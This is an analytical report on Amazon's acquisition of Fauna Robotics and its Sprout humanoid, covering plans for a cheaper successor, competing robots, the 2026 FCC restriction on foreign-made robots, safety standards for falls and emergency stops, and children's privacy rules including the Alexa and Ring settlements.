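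One of Carlone's recent papers describes VGGT-SLAM, a mapping method built around VGGT, a neural network that estimates three-dimensional shape from ordinary pictures. Amazon's job listing for a mapping specialist, *Sr. Applied Scientist, Fauna Robotics*, gives VGGT as an example of useful experience. Many mapping researchers use VGGT, so the listing is weak evidence of a link to Carlone. It is better evidence that Amazon was considering replacements for Sprout's own mapping program, which it had acquired only months before.

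### A cheaper successor to Sprout

The most informative document about Fauna's work is Amazon's *Sr. Manager, Hardware Development, Fauna* (2026), a job listing posted on 19 May. The manager would take a "next-generation robot platform" from first design to mass production and cut the cost of its parts to less than half that of the current platform. Amazon planned to build "thousands of units" with a contract manufacturer.

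According to Amazon's *Principal Product Manager, Fauna*, this robot would bridge "our current developer platform and mass-market product", and Amazon would use it to test a cheaper design that could pass safety certification for unattended operation in homes. Amazon therefore seems to have planned at least two robots after Sprout, an intermediate one made in the thousands and then one for the mass market. Amazon's advertisement for the industrial designer mentioned products that would "serve millions of customers", but recruiters make such claims freely, and the figure of thousands is more useful because it describes a specific job.

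Much of the saving would come from how Amazon makes the parts. It wanted to replace parts of Sprout's structure with lighter moulded, cast and stamped components, which need expensive tools but cost little each to make. If a machined part costs $150, and a moulded one costs $10 plus $40,000 for the mould, moulding becomes cheaper after about 290 parts. Making the part for 50 robots would cost $7,500 by machining and $40,500 by moulding, while making it for 3,000 robots would cost $450,000 by machining and $70,000 by moulding. This is why a plan to make thousands of robots matters even if Amazon never sells that model to households.

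Amazon also wanted a cheaper computer and fewer or cheaper sensors. In 2025, Nvidia sold a developer kit with the same type of computer as Sprout's for about $2,000, more than Astro's full price. A cheaper chip would have less capacity for large neural networks. Amazon could run the networks for conversation over the internet, as it does with Alexa, but not those for balance.

If Sprout's price fell in line with a 50 percent cut in the cost of its parts, it would drop to $25,000, more than 15 times Astro's last price. Making more robots would reduce the price further by spreading staff costs. At 5,000 robots a year, a $12.5 million team adds only $2,500 to each. Amazon could also sell the robot at a loss, as it has with some other devices. The listings give no target price, so a household version at a few thousand dollars is possible, but no documents support it.

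The robot must also do more by itself. On 8 April, two weeks after the purchase was announced, Amazon advertised for someone to build a teleoperation programme that would collect data and evaluate the robot's trained policies (*Technical Program Manager, Fauna*, 2026). Since Sprout came with no policy for handling objects, a permanent team of operators is the obvious next step. Ten operators each recording four usable hours a day would produce about 10,000 hours in a working year, or 300,000 demonstrations of a two-minute chore. Recording them all in one office would limit their value because homes vary so much.

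Other listings suggest that Amazon was preparing for production while still designing the robot. On its jobs site, Amazon advertised for a *Sr. Program Manager- Supply Chain, Fauna* to choose suppliers, forecast demand and keep the contract manufacturer stocked with parts. A listing for a mechanical engineer still called for quick prototypes made with 3D printers and machine tools. The listings give no launch date, and Astro, a much simpler machine, was still not on general release a year after its announcement.

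### Whether the new robot is a humanoid

Amazon has not said that its household product will be a humanoid or that it will use Sprout's design. The intermediate robot's design is easier to predict. Amazon compares the robot's cost with that of Fauna's "current platform", almost certainly Sprout, and wrote in a listing for a customer-support manager that support for "our humanoid robots" would begin with researchers and later extend to consumers. Fauna's hardware project will therefore most likely produce a robot with Sprout's general shape but different parts.

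The Personal Robotics Group was interested in a robot similar to Sprout before Amazon acquired Fauna. Amazon's job listing of 10 February, *Sr. Applied Scientist, PRG (Personal Robotics Group)* (2026), is for a specialist in "whole-body manipulation" and in movement policies trained by reinforcement learning. These methods suit a robot that must balance while using its arms. Amazon also wanted "vision-aided locomotion", which Sprout lacked. The listing does not mention two legs, and the same methods work for a four-legged robot such as Rivr's.

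This listing also changes the likely explanation for the purchase, because Amazon was already hiring people to build robots that walk and handle things. Fauna gave it a finished body and a team that had taken one through production, which probably saved the group a year or more.

Fauna and the older part of the group may still be developing different products. Fauna's hardware job was in New York, while the February job was in Sunnyvale, where Lab126 has its headquarters. But Amazon also advertised Fauna mapping jobs in Sunnyvale, which suggests that the teams were beginning to share software. A walking robot and a wheeled one could use the same mapping software, since both benefit from a map of the home.

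### Sprout after the sale

Amazon kept the developer business going. It advertised for someone to run Fauna's sales process, from a customer's first inquiry through quotation and contract to delivery, so it was probably not about to withdraw the product. In November, Newsroom America still gave Sprout's price as $50,000 and its height as 3.5 feet (107 centimetres), and did not mention a new version.

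Newsroom America also said Sprout could hold conversations, as Bloomberg had in March, but neither report shows whether Amazon had added this ability since January. In April, Fauna Robotics' blog still listed only the January launch essay, though customers may have received software updates without a public announcement.

Research by outside laboratories would take longer to appear, because a university that received its Sprout in February would need months to design an experiment and more months to publish the results at a conference or in a journal. New York University and the University of California San Diego, both early customers, have reasons to publish, and their results would be the first independent evidence of how often the robot falls or fails. Neither the November news reports nor Amazon's job listings mention such a result, but sources of that kind would probably leave one out.

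### Rival robots and their prices

Sprout is unusual in being small, expensive and aimed at programmers. The table compares it with other humanoids using the makers' published specifications, except for the G1's price, which is from Sacra. Prices and delivery plans date from each robot's launch unless otherwise noted.

| Robot and maker | Height | Weight | Price | Delivery | Use of remote operators |
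|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprout, Fauna | 107 cm | 22.7 kg | $50,000 | On sale to developers since January 2026 | The buyer steers or programs it |
| Neo, 1X | 168 cm | 30 kg | $20,000, or $499 a month | Orders since October 2025, first US homes planned for 2026 | 1X staff can take over for chores it has not learned |
| G1, Unitree | 132 cm | 35 kg | From about $13,800 | On sale, including in the US | The buyer steers or programs it |
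| R1, Unitree | 121 cm | About 25 kg | From $5,900 in July 2025 | On sale, including in the US | The buyer steers or programs it |
| Figure 03, Figure | About 170 cm | About 60 kg | None announced | Shown in October 2025, before any general sale | Figure's aim is to need none |
| Bumi, Noetix | 94 cm | 12 kg | 9,998 yuan (about $1,400) | Orders in China since late 2025 | The buyer steers or programs it |

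Neo is the closest rival to the household robot that Amazon seems to want. 1X, a California-based company with Norwegian roots, designed it for chores such as tidying and fetching. When Neo cannot do a chore, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a headset controls the robot remotely. 1X then uses the recordings to help train Neo to do the chore by itself. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal*, who tried Neo before its launch, did not see it do any chore autonomously.

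Remote operators are a costly substitute for autonomy. At $20 an hour, one hour of help a day costs about $600 a month, more than 1X's monthly charge for the whole robot. The business works only if Neo soon needs less help or owners rarely book sessions. Amazon faces a similar choice about remote operators. Its April listing described teleoperation as a way to collect data and test the robot, and did not mention operators serving customers.

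Figure, another Californian company, has focused more on controlling the robot with a single neural network. It has shown its robots loading a dishwasher and folding laundry. Those tasks are harder than anything in Sprout's January software, but a company's videos do not show how often a task fails. Without a price, it is also unclear whether Figure is competing for the same households.

Noetix, a Beijing startup, took the opposite approach with Bumi, a robot mainly for education and entertainment that is shorter than Sprout and costs about a thirty-fifth as much. Bumi is evidence that a small humanoid can be very cheap if its buyers do not expect it to do physical work. Sunday, a Californian startup, designed its robot Memo for physical work but gave it wheels instead of legs. It announced the two-armed robot in November 2025 and planned to place the first 50 in homes from late 2026. Because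 of its wheels, Memo cannot climb stairs, but unlike a legged robot, it does not fall when the power fails.

### Why a laboratory might pay $50,000

Unitree's basic G1 has a list price less than a third of Sprout's, but it lacks the programming access that most research requires. Laboratories normally buy the EDU version instead. American dealers asked tens of thousands of dollars for it in 2025, depending mostly on the computer and the hands. The difference in price between Sprout and a G1 suitable for research can therefore be fairly small.

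Sprout also comes with mapping, route planning, headset control and a connection for language models. A laboratory could add these to a G1, partly with free software, but someone would have to make them work together. If a research engineer costs $100,000 a year, the $36,200 price difference between Sprout and the basic G1 would pay for a little over four months of that work. A team that studies how people respond to robots might easily spend that long on it before its first experiment, but a team that already has a working G1 and a student who knows it well would save almost no time by buying Sprout.

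The case for Sprout is strongest when people will touch the robot. Assuming that each robot's centre of mass is at half its height, a falling G1 releases about 230 joules, a falling R1 about 150 and a falling Sprout about 120. Because the R1 is fairly close to Sprout on this measure and costs roughly an eighth as much, low weight alone is a weak reason to choose Sprout over it. Sprout's soft panels, yielding joints and separate safety processors are better reasons. A laboratory that wants to put a robot in a room with children might well pay for them, though it would still need to do its own safety tests.

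Hospitals and defence contractors also have to consider where the robot sends its data, though a university laboratory studying how robots walk in an empty room may not care. Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, reported in 2025 that the G1 sent status data to servers in China without telling the user.

Sprout is the wrong choice for much other research. The G1 is available with jointed hands, while Sprout's grippers only open and close. Many groups have published work on the G1, so a newcomer can reuse their simulation models and compare results on the same robot. A laboratory studying acrobatic movement would gain little from a robot trained to avoid forceful corrections. A teacher who needs robots for a class could buy ten R1s for slightly more than the price of one Sprout.

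Amazon's ownership makes Fauna less likely to run out of money, but Amazon has withdrawn robots before and is now developing one whose computer and sensors differ from Sprout's. Before signing a contract, a laboratory planning a five-year project should probably ask Fauna how long it will supply parts and software for the current model.

### The American decision on foreign-made robots

American buyers may have fewer cheap robots to choose from in future. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and other communications equipment, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. Equipment on the list cannot receive the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States.

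The headline of the Associated Press report on the decision, published by Scripps News as *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), is broader than the rule. The restriction applies only to new models, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Shops can still import and sell models that the FCC had already authorised, and owners can keep using their robots. The rule also does not affect the federal government's own purchases, which is odd for a measure based on national security, although other laws may cover them.

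A group of executive-branch agencies, not the FCC, made the judgment about risk. In its formal notice, the FCC (2026) wrote that the agencies had sent it their decision the day before, and that the law then required it to update the list. The agencies argued that networked robots could collect data for foreign intelligence services or come under an attacker's control, and that dependence on foreign robots made American supply chains vulnerable. The Department of War, the administration's current name for the Defense Department, can grant exemptions.

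Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, an analysis by a law firm, sets out the definition. A device counts as an advanced robot if it meets all of these conditions:

- it can move or navigate on the ground
- it can operate at a distance from a person, by following commands or reacting to its sensors
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station
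- it has a sensor for its surroundings, a network connection and software that controls navigation, data collection or remote operation

Every robot in the table meets the definition. It excludes drones and cars, which other rules cover, and fixed factory arms, which cannot move around.

A robot is foreign-produced, regardless of the company's nationality, unless its maker builds it in the United States and American components account for more than 65 percent of the total cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. The government waives the component test for commercially available off-the-shelf products, but those still have to be made in the United States.

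#### Unitree's sales

The FCC's decision had not stopped Unitree's American sales when the company reported on it three days later. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) summarises the prospectus that Unitree had updated for its stock-market listing. The G1, R1 and larger H2 humanoids, along with the company's main four-legged robots, already had authorisation, so Unitree could continue to sell them. Ma was writing for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, but this part of the account comes from the prospectus, in which Unitree had to warn investors of risks, and it agrees with the FCC's fact sheet.

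Unitree's future models are at much greater risk, because it cannot sell a new robot in the United States without an exemption. It also warned that the FCC might later revoke the existing authorisations. According to Ma, four sources told Reuters that the government was likely to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Morrison Foerster thought an application would very probably fail if the maker's supply chain relied heavily on China. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and threatened countermeasures.

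The United States accounted for 13.3 percent of Unitree's revenue in the latest period in its prospectus, down from 19.5 percent in the period before. Losing all its American sales would hurt Unitree, but would not threaten the company as losing China would. The American share may have fallen only because sales elsewhere grew faster. The figure also includes four-legged robots, so it does not show how many G1s American laboratories buy.

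Improving an authorised robot can make it harder to sell. Morrison Foerster pointed out that even a minor hardware change can require a new or revised authorisation, which the listing could block. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allowed software updates that reduce harm to American consumers until at least 1 January 2029. In October the agency also let a maker change the hardware of an already authorised robot, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This was the first such waiver for a robot, and Wiley expected the agency to consider others while it worked on permanent rules.

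A laboratory can therefore still buy a G1, so Sprout does not yet gain much from the ban. Sprout's advantage should grow over several years if Unitree replaces the G1 with a model that Americans cannot buy. American researchers would then have to choose between an ageing Chinese robot and a more expensive domestic one, which could slow their work.

#### Fauna's own production

The rule could also affect Amazon. Fauna said in January that it made Sprout in the United States with parts from a global supply chain. But in *Mechnical Engineer, Fauna* (2026), a job listing posted on 21 May, Amazon sought an engineer to prepare parts for production with "our overseas manufacturing partners". That was two months before the FCC's decision, and Amazon may have changed its plans since.

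If those partners make only the parts, Amazon could assemble the next robot in the United States, but it would then have to pass the component test or qualify for the off-the-shelf waiver. The waiver may be hard to use for a new model because federal purchasing rules define an off-the-shelf product as one that already sells in substantial quantities, and a robot cannot go on sale until the FCC authorises it.

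If an overseas company assembles the finished robot, Amazon would need an exemption from the Department of War, even though it is an American company. According to Morrison Foerster, an applicant has to provide full details of its owners, a list of every component, and a dated plan, with money committed, for moving production to the United States. Applications close on 1 January 2028. Amazon can afford such a plan more easily than a startup could, but American assembly and parts would probably raise the robot's cost, and Amazon wanted the parts to cost less than half as much as Sprout's.

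## Safety and privacy requirements for a robot in homes and schools

Amazon wants Sprout's successor to pass safety certification for unattended use in homes. Fauna advertised its robots at launch as "safe to be around anyone from adults to children to pets", but as of December 2026 neither company had published such a certificate for Sprout or the results of any test of how badly it could injure someone.

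### Energy, injury tests and certificates

There is public evidence that Sprout's design lowers the energy of a collision. A buyer could also take Fauna's statement to mean that someone has tested the robot for injury risk or that an independent body has certified it for use around children, but there is no public evidence for either claim.

Sprout might knock a toddler over by walking into one, but its falls are far more dangerous. At an assumed walking speed of 0.3 metres per second, its kinetic energy is ½ × 22.7 × 0.3², or about 1 joule, compared with roughly 100 joules in a fall.

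*Fauna Sprout* includes a photograph of a child's hand squeezing the robot, but no measurements of what happens when the robot squeezes a child or falls on one. Accident records cannot provide this information yet because there are so few humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

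A laboratory could test for head injuries by letting Sprout fall onto a child-sized crash-test dummy. Car-safety engineers convert the acceleration of a dummy's head into a number called the head injury criterion. For a steady acceleration, it is

HIC = T × a^2.5

where T is the duration in seconds and a is the acceleration in multiples of g. American car-safety rules set a limit of 700 for a dummy the size of a six-year-old and 570 for one the size of a three-year-old. Padding that doubles the stopping distance halves the acceleration and doubles its duration, which cuts the score by about 65 percent (2 × 0.5^2.5 = 0.35). Sprout's soft panels could therefore make a large difference, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they are thick enough.

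Certification means an independent laboratory has checked a product against a named standard. In the United States, products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under need a certificate based on tests at a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. That rule does not cover a robot for adult developers and might not cover a household robot marketed to the whole family.

Other makers have been more cautious than Fauna. Hello Robot sells Stretch, a wheeled research robot that weighs about as much as Sprout. Its *Robot Safety Guide* warns that the robot can cause injury or death, and that researchers who use it near children do so at their own risk. Amazon's *Safety & Compliance Information for Astro* made owners responsible for alerting bystanders to the robot and training them to behave safely around it. These warnings are partly meant to limit the companies' liability,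 so they do not show that either robot is more dangerous than Sprout.

### What ISO 13482 requires

The main international standard for a household version of Sprout is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2014 edition covers personal-care robots. BSI, the British standards body, divides these into mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. A robot that fetches things around the house would be a mobile servant.

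ISO 13482 requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of its own robot and reduce them. The 2024 draft of the revised edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), treats most hazards in the same order. For an elbow joint that could trap a child's finger, a manufacturer would work roughly as follows:

1. Redesign the joint to remove the gap, or use a motor too weak to injure a finger.
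2. Add a safeguard against any remaining risk, such as a sensor that stops the arm.
3. Warn the user about whatever danger is left.
4. Check by measurement or inspection that the protection works.

A manufacturer should remove a hazard when it can rather than rely on a warning, which young children cannot read.

Electronic safeguards also have to be reliable, and how reliable depends on how severe the injury could be, how likely the hazard is and whether a person could avoid it. The draft builds on a general standard for machine controls in which "performance level d", for example, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If 10,000 household robots each ran three hours a day, they would run for about 11 million hours a year in total, so a safeguard at that level could fail up to 11 times a year across all of them. Each failure would leave a robot without that protection,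 but someone would be injured only if they needed it at the time.

The draft has separate clauses on instability while a robot is travelling, carrying a load or colliding with something. It also covers power failure, limits on force, autonomous decisions and unauthorised use. New clauses deal with cybersecurity and data privacy. In a footnote, ISO told manufacturers to consider whether some of the body measurements and movement speeds in related standards apply to children and elderly people; for example, a gap that is safe for an adult's finger may not be safe for a child's.

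Jae-Seong Lee, a technology-policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, objects that the revision sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and has no means of enforcement, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). The objection about testing is somewhat overstated, since the 2024 draft contains an example of a braking-distance test and sections on verification throughout. But manufacturers would still have a lot of freedom to decide how much contact with a child is acceptable. The lack of enforcement is common to ISO standards, which are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. An annex links the draft to the European Union's new machinery regulation, so manufacturers may be able to use the standard to show that they comply with European law.

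In June 2026, ISO listed the revision of ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting formal approval. By August, the testing company Intertek was advertising a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, on the "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". This suggests ISO published the revision in the second half of the year or was about to, but ISO has not confirmed it. Amazon could also seek certification under UL 3300, a North American standard that covers service and education robots.

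### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

Sprout's emergency stop could make it fall, because a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Engineers call an immediate power cut a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to rest under control before it loses power.

On a walking humanoid, a category 0 stop may be more dangerous than the hazard it was meant to stop, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. Suppose a standing Sprout has trapped a child's finger in its elbow and a parent presses the stop button. The motors lose power, so the arm goes limp and frees the finger, but the robot then falls, possibly onto the child.

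It would fall quickly. A stiff robot with no power topples roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and while its lean is small, the angle grows as

θ = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where θ₀ is the starting lean, t is the time and h is the height of the centre of mass. If Sprout is leaning by 2 degrees and its centre of mass is 0.55 metres up, it reaches 30 degrees in about 0.8 seconds. A limp robot would also fold at the knees, so it might come down sooner. A 1.70-metre robot of the same shape would take about 26 percent longer, which means that Sprout's small size makes its falls less energetic but leaves people less time to get out of the way.

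A category 1 stop could make the robot sit or kneel before it lost power. Sprout already has controllers for both movements, but the movements take time and need working motors, sensors and software. Releasing the arms at once while the legs keep balancing might be better. Neither method would help if the battery failed, but engineers can short-circuit the windings of some motors so that they resist movement without power, which would slow the collapse. Fauna has not explained which of these methods, if any, Sprout uses.

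This is why standards bodies treat balancing robots as a separate problem. A study group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE identified falls as the main safety problem, according to MIT Technology Review. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, Prather also ranked stability first and wrote that no current standard fully addressed the risks of dynamic balance. He proposed that some organisations define how to measure stability while others set rules for how a humanoid should behave when it starts to lose its balance.

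ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, one of the earlier stages. The draft of ISO 13482 went to a vote in August 2024 and was still awaiting final approval almost two years later. At a similar pace, ISO 25785-1 would probably not come out before 2028.

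Even then, the standard would not apply to Sprout in a home or an ordinary classroom. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and ISO refers makers of household robots to ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, as Sprout's can be when someone wears the headset. Amazon could still use the standard's methods for testing falls.

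A separate standard for household robots may eventually be more useful. BSI, the British standards body, released *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) as a draft for comment on 23 January. China has moved faster on humanoids. It approved its first six national standards for them in October, to take effect in 2027, the Chinese news site 新浪科技 reported. The Chinese standards would matter to Amazon mainly if it sold the robot in China.

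### What Sprout records and where the sound goes

Sprout captures colour video and speech, and builds a three-dimensional map of the rooms it explores. When an operator controls it with a headset, it also sends them live video and audio, and a developer can record the camera images.

Fauna has not named a default speech service. Its closest integrations are with Deepgram and ElevenLabs. When a developer uses both, Deepgram receives the speaker's voice, the developer's chosen language model receives a transcript, and ElevenLabs receives only the text of the reply, which can still include a child's name. A developer who runs Nvidia's Riva and a language model on a local computer could keep the whole conversation inside the building.

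The wake phrase, "hey robot", reduces how much the robot sends, but the robot can still start listening by mistake. Fauna built its detector on openWakeWord, an open-source program whose developers aim for fewer than one false activation every two hours. At that limit, a robot in a classroom could activate by mistake three times in a six-hour day, and it might pick up children who had not spoken to it.

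Fauna Robotics' *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company collect sensor data, activity logs and diagnostic information, but does not specify whether sensor data includes camera images. It asks people under 18 not to use Fauna's products or send it personal data. This restriction is reasonable for a developer tool, but hard to reconcile with a robot that Cochran wants in homes and schools. The policy also does not cover what business customers do with data, so a school or company running a Sprout would need its own rules. If Fauna is sold, the policy allows it to transfer all the personal data it holds to the buyer, so Amazon may have acquired whatever data early customers' robots had sent.

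Amazon used a more protective arrangement for some of Astro's data. According to Amazon, Astro processed its navigation data on the robot and sent video or images to the cloud only for features such as live viewing, video calls and recorded patrols. A household humanoid could do the same for walking and mapping. Keeping data on the robot would be harder for object handling, because Amazon would learn a great deal from video of the robot failing in real homes, and that video would often include the family. If Amazon also used remote operators, visitors might not realise that a person was watching. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that people may not know whether a remote operator or software is controlling a robot.

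### The children's privacy rule

The main American restriction on a robot's recordings of children is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA). It applies to companies that run online services directed at children under 13, or that know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. Internet-connected toys count as online services. Companies must tell parents what they collect and normally get verifiable parental consent before collecting it.

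The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Several of them bear directly on a robot like Sprout:

- Personal information now includes biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, face templates and patterns of walking. The rule already covered photographs, videos and recordings of a child's voice.
- Companies need separate consent to share a child's information with another company, unless the sharing is integral to the service. The Commission does not regard training artificial intelligence as integral.
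- Companies may keep the information only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose for which they collected it, and they must have a written retention policy.
- They must have a written security programme suited to the sensitivity of the data.

The rule has an exception for voice commands. A company may collect a recording of a child's voice without consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request, does not share it, deletes it immediately afterwards and collects no other personal information with it. A smart speaker can meet those conditions more easily than a robot that also sends video of the child to the cloud.

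Sending a child's question to a speech service for transcription would probably be integral to a talking robot, but letting that service keep the recording to improve its own products would probably need separate consent. Amazon would face the same issue if it wanted to train a control policy on video of a child. A robot for the whole family might fall outside the rule at first, but once a parent had set up a profile for a seven-year-old, Amazon could hardly deny knowing that a child was using it.

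Classrooms are more complicated because one robot records children from many families. For the classroom version of its children's robot Moxie, Embodied (2024) required full consent from the parents of every child who used it. The robot could not work without processing audio and video, so a child whose parents refused could not use it. The Commission has long allowed schools to consent for parents when a company uses the data only for education, but it left that arrangement out of the 2025 amendments. A walking robot's cameras also capture children who are not taking part in the lesson, and a school would struggle to keep one child out of view all day.

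The government has already applied the rule to robot toys. In September 2025, it accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable toy robots, of letting another Chinese company collect children's locations through Apitor's app without parental consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay. The case involved a supplier's component, so Amazon would have to check any speech, mapping and analytics software that suppliers provide for its robot, as well as its own code.

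### The Alexa and Ring cases

Amazon has more to prove on children's privacy than most robot makers. On 31 May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department announced a settlement over Alexa, and the Commission announced another over Ring.

In the Alexa case, the government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and sometimes kept the transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the recordings. It also alleged that Amazon kept location data that users had asked it to delete. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. According to the government, Amazon wanted the recordings partly because children speak differently from adults, so their data helped it improve Alexa. Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty and delete inactive child profiles. The order also barred Amazon from creating or improving products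 with data that people had asked it to delete.

The Commission alleged that Ring had let any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. In 2017, the year before Amazon bought Ring, one employee viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 women's cameras, including some in bedrooms and bathrooms. The Commission also accused Ring of protecting accounts poorly against attackers who tried stolen or guessed passwords. These attackers got into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers, and some used the cameras' speakers to threaten or insult people, including children. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds and to delete certain videos and any algorithms it had developed from them.

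Amazon disputed the claims about Alexa and Ring and denied breaking the law, but said the settlements put the matters behind it. Ring said it had dealt with the problems years earlier, before the Commission's inquiry began. Because Amazon settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The problems in each case could also arise with a household robot. Amazon would again have a commercial reason to keep recordings of children, this time to improve the robot's speech and movement, and staff or contractors could again misuse a family's videos. A hacker who took over a robot might be able to drive it to a child's bedroom, whereas a Ring camera stays where the owner put it. The orders also create a financial risk for Amazon. If it trained a control policy on footage it had no right to keep, regulators might require it to delete the policy, which could undo months of work.

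The settlements give Amazon a strong incentive not to repeat these practices. However, in March 2025 it removed a setting that had let owners of some Echo speakers process their requests without sending recordings to the cloud. Amazon said the new version of Alexa needed the cloud's computing power. A robot that relied on the same service would probably also have to send recordings to the cloud.

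### What social robots have done for children

In Fauna Robotics' launch essay, Cochran argued for putting robots in homes and schools because a physical robot can be present in a way that software cannot. He also pointed to labour shortages in education, healthcare and elder care. Fauna told Oitzman that it wanted Sprout to be a platform for education and therapy. Field studies give Cochran's argument some support, but nearly all of the robots in them stayed in one place.

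Brian Scassellati and colleagues placed a Jibo robot in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 (*Improving social skills in children with ASD using a long-term, in-home social robot*, 2018). For a month, each child spent 30 minutes a day with the robot and a caregiver, playing games about emotions, other people's points of view and the order of events. The robot adjusted the difficulty to the child's progress. Afterwards, the children were better at joint attention (focusing on something together with another person) when they were with an adult and the robot was absent. Caregivers also reported that the children communicated more. Improvement with people is more impressive than improvement at the robot's games. But the sample was small, and because there was no comparison group, some of the gain may have come from the daily half-hour with a caregiver.

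*Second Language Tutoring using Social Robots* (Vogt et al., 2019) tested whether adding a robot to tablet lessons helped children learn more. The study gave 194 Dutch children aged about five seven English vocabulary lessons at school. Some learned from a tablet with a Nao, a humanoid about 58 centimetres tall, and others from the tablet alone. Both groups learned more words than a control group that had no English lessons, but the children with the robot did no better than those with only the tablet. Nao can walk, but it stayed beside the tablet for these lessons. The result seriously weakens the case for selling a $50,000 robot as a vocabulary teacher. It weakens the case less for therapy or for lessons that involve moving objects, which a tablet can't do.

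Children can also stay attached to a robot long after they stop using it. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao Zhao and Rhonda McEwen, 2025) followed up with 19 families four years after the families received Luka, an owl-shaped robot that reads picture books aloud. Eighteen still had it, although most of the children had outgrown its books. Some families treated it as a keepsake or almost as a member of the household. The families had volunteered for the research, so they may have been fonder of the robot than most.

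Whether such attachment is good for a child depends partly on how long the company supports the robot. A child can keep an old Luka on a shelf, but a robot that relies on a company's servers may suddenly stop talking. When Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing and that Moxie would probably stop working, parents had to explain this to their children. Amazon is far less likely to run out of money, but it chose to disable the business version of Astro.

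Walking would let Sprout do things that the study robots could not, such as bringing a toy to a child with limited mobility, joining a game on the floor or leading a child to another room. None of these studies measured whether such abilities help children. Walking also brings a risk of falls and would let the robot take its camera almost anywhere in the house. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards and social effects.

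A school that wants to try Sprout now could avoid much of the physical risk by keeping it seated with an adult in the room, and could run the speech software locally. The robot could still talk, gesture and hand over objects. Researchers could compare a seated Sprout with a walking one in the same lessons to see whether walking helps children enough to justify the danger.
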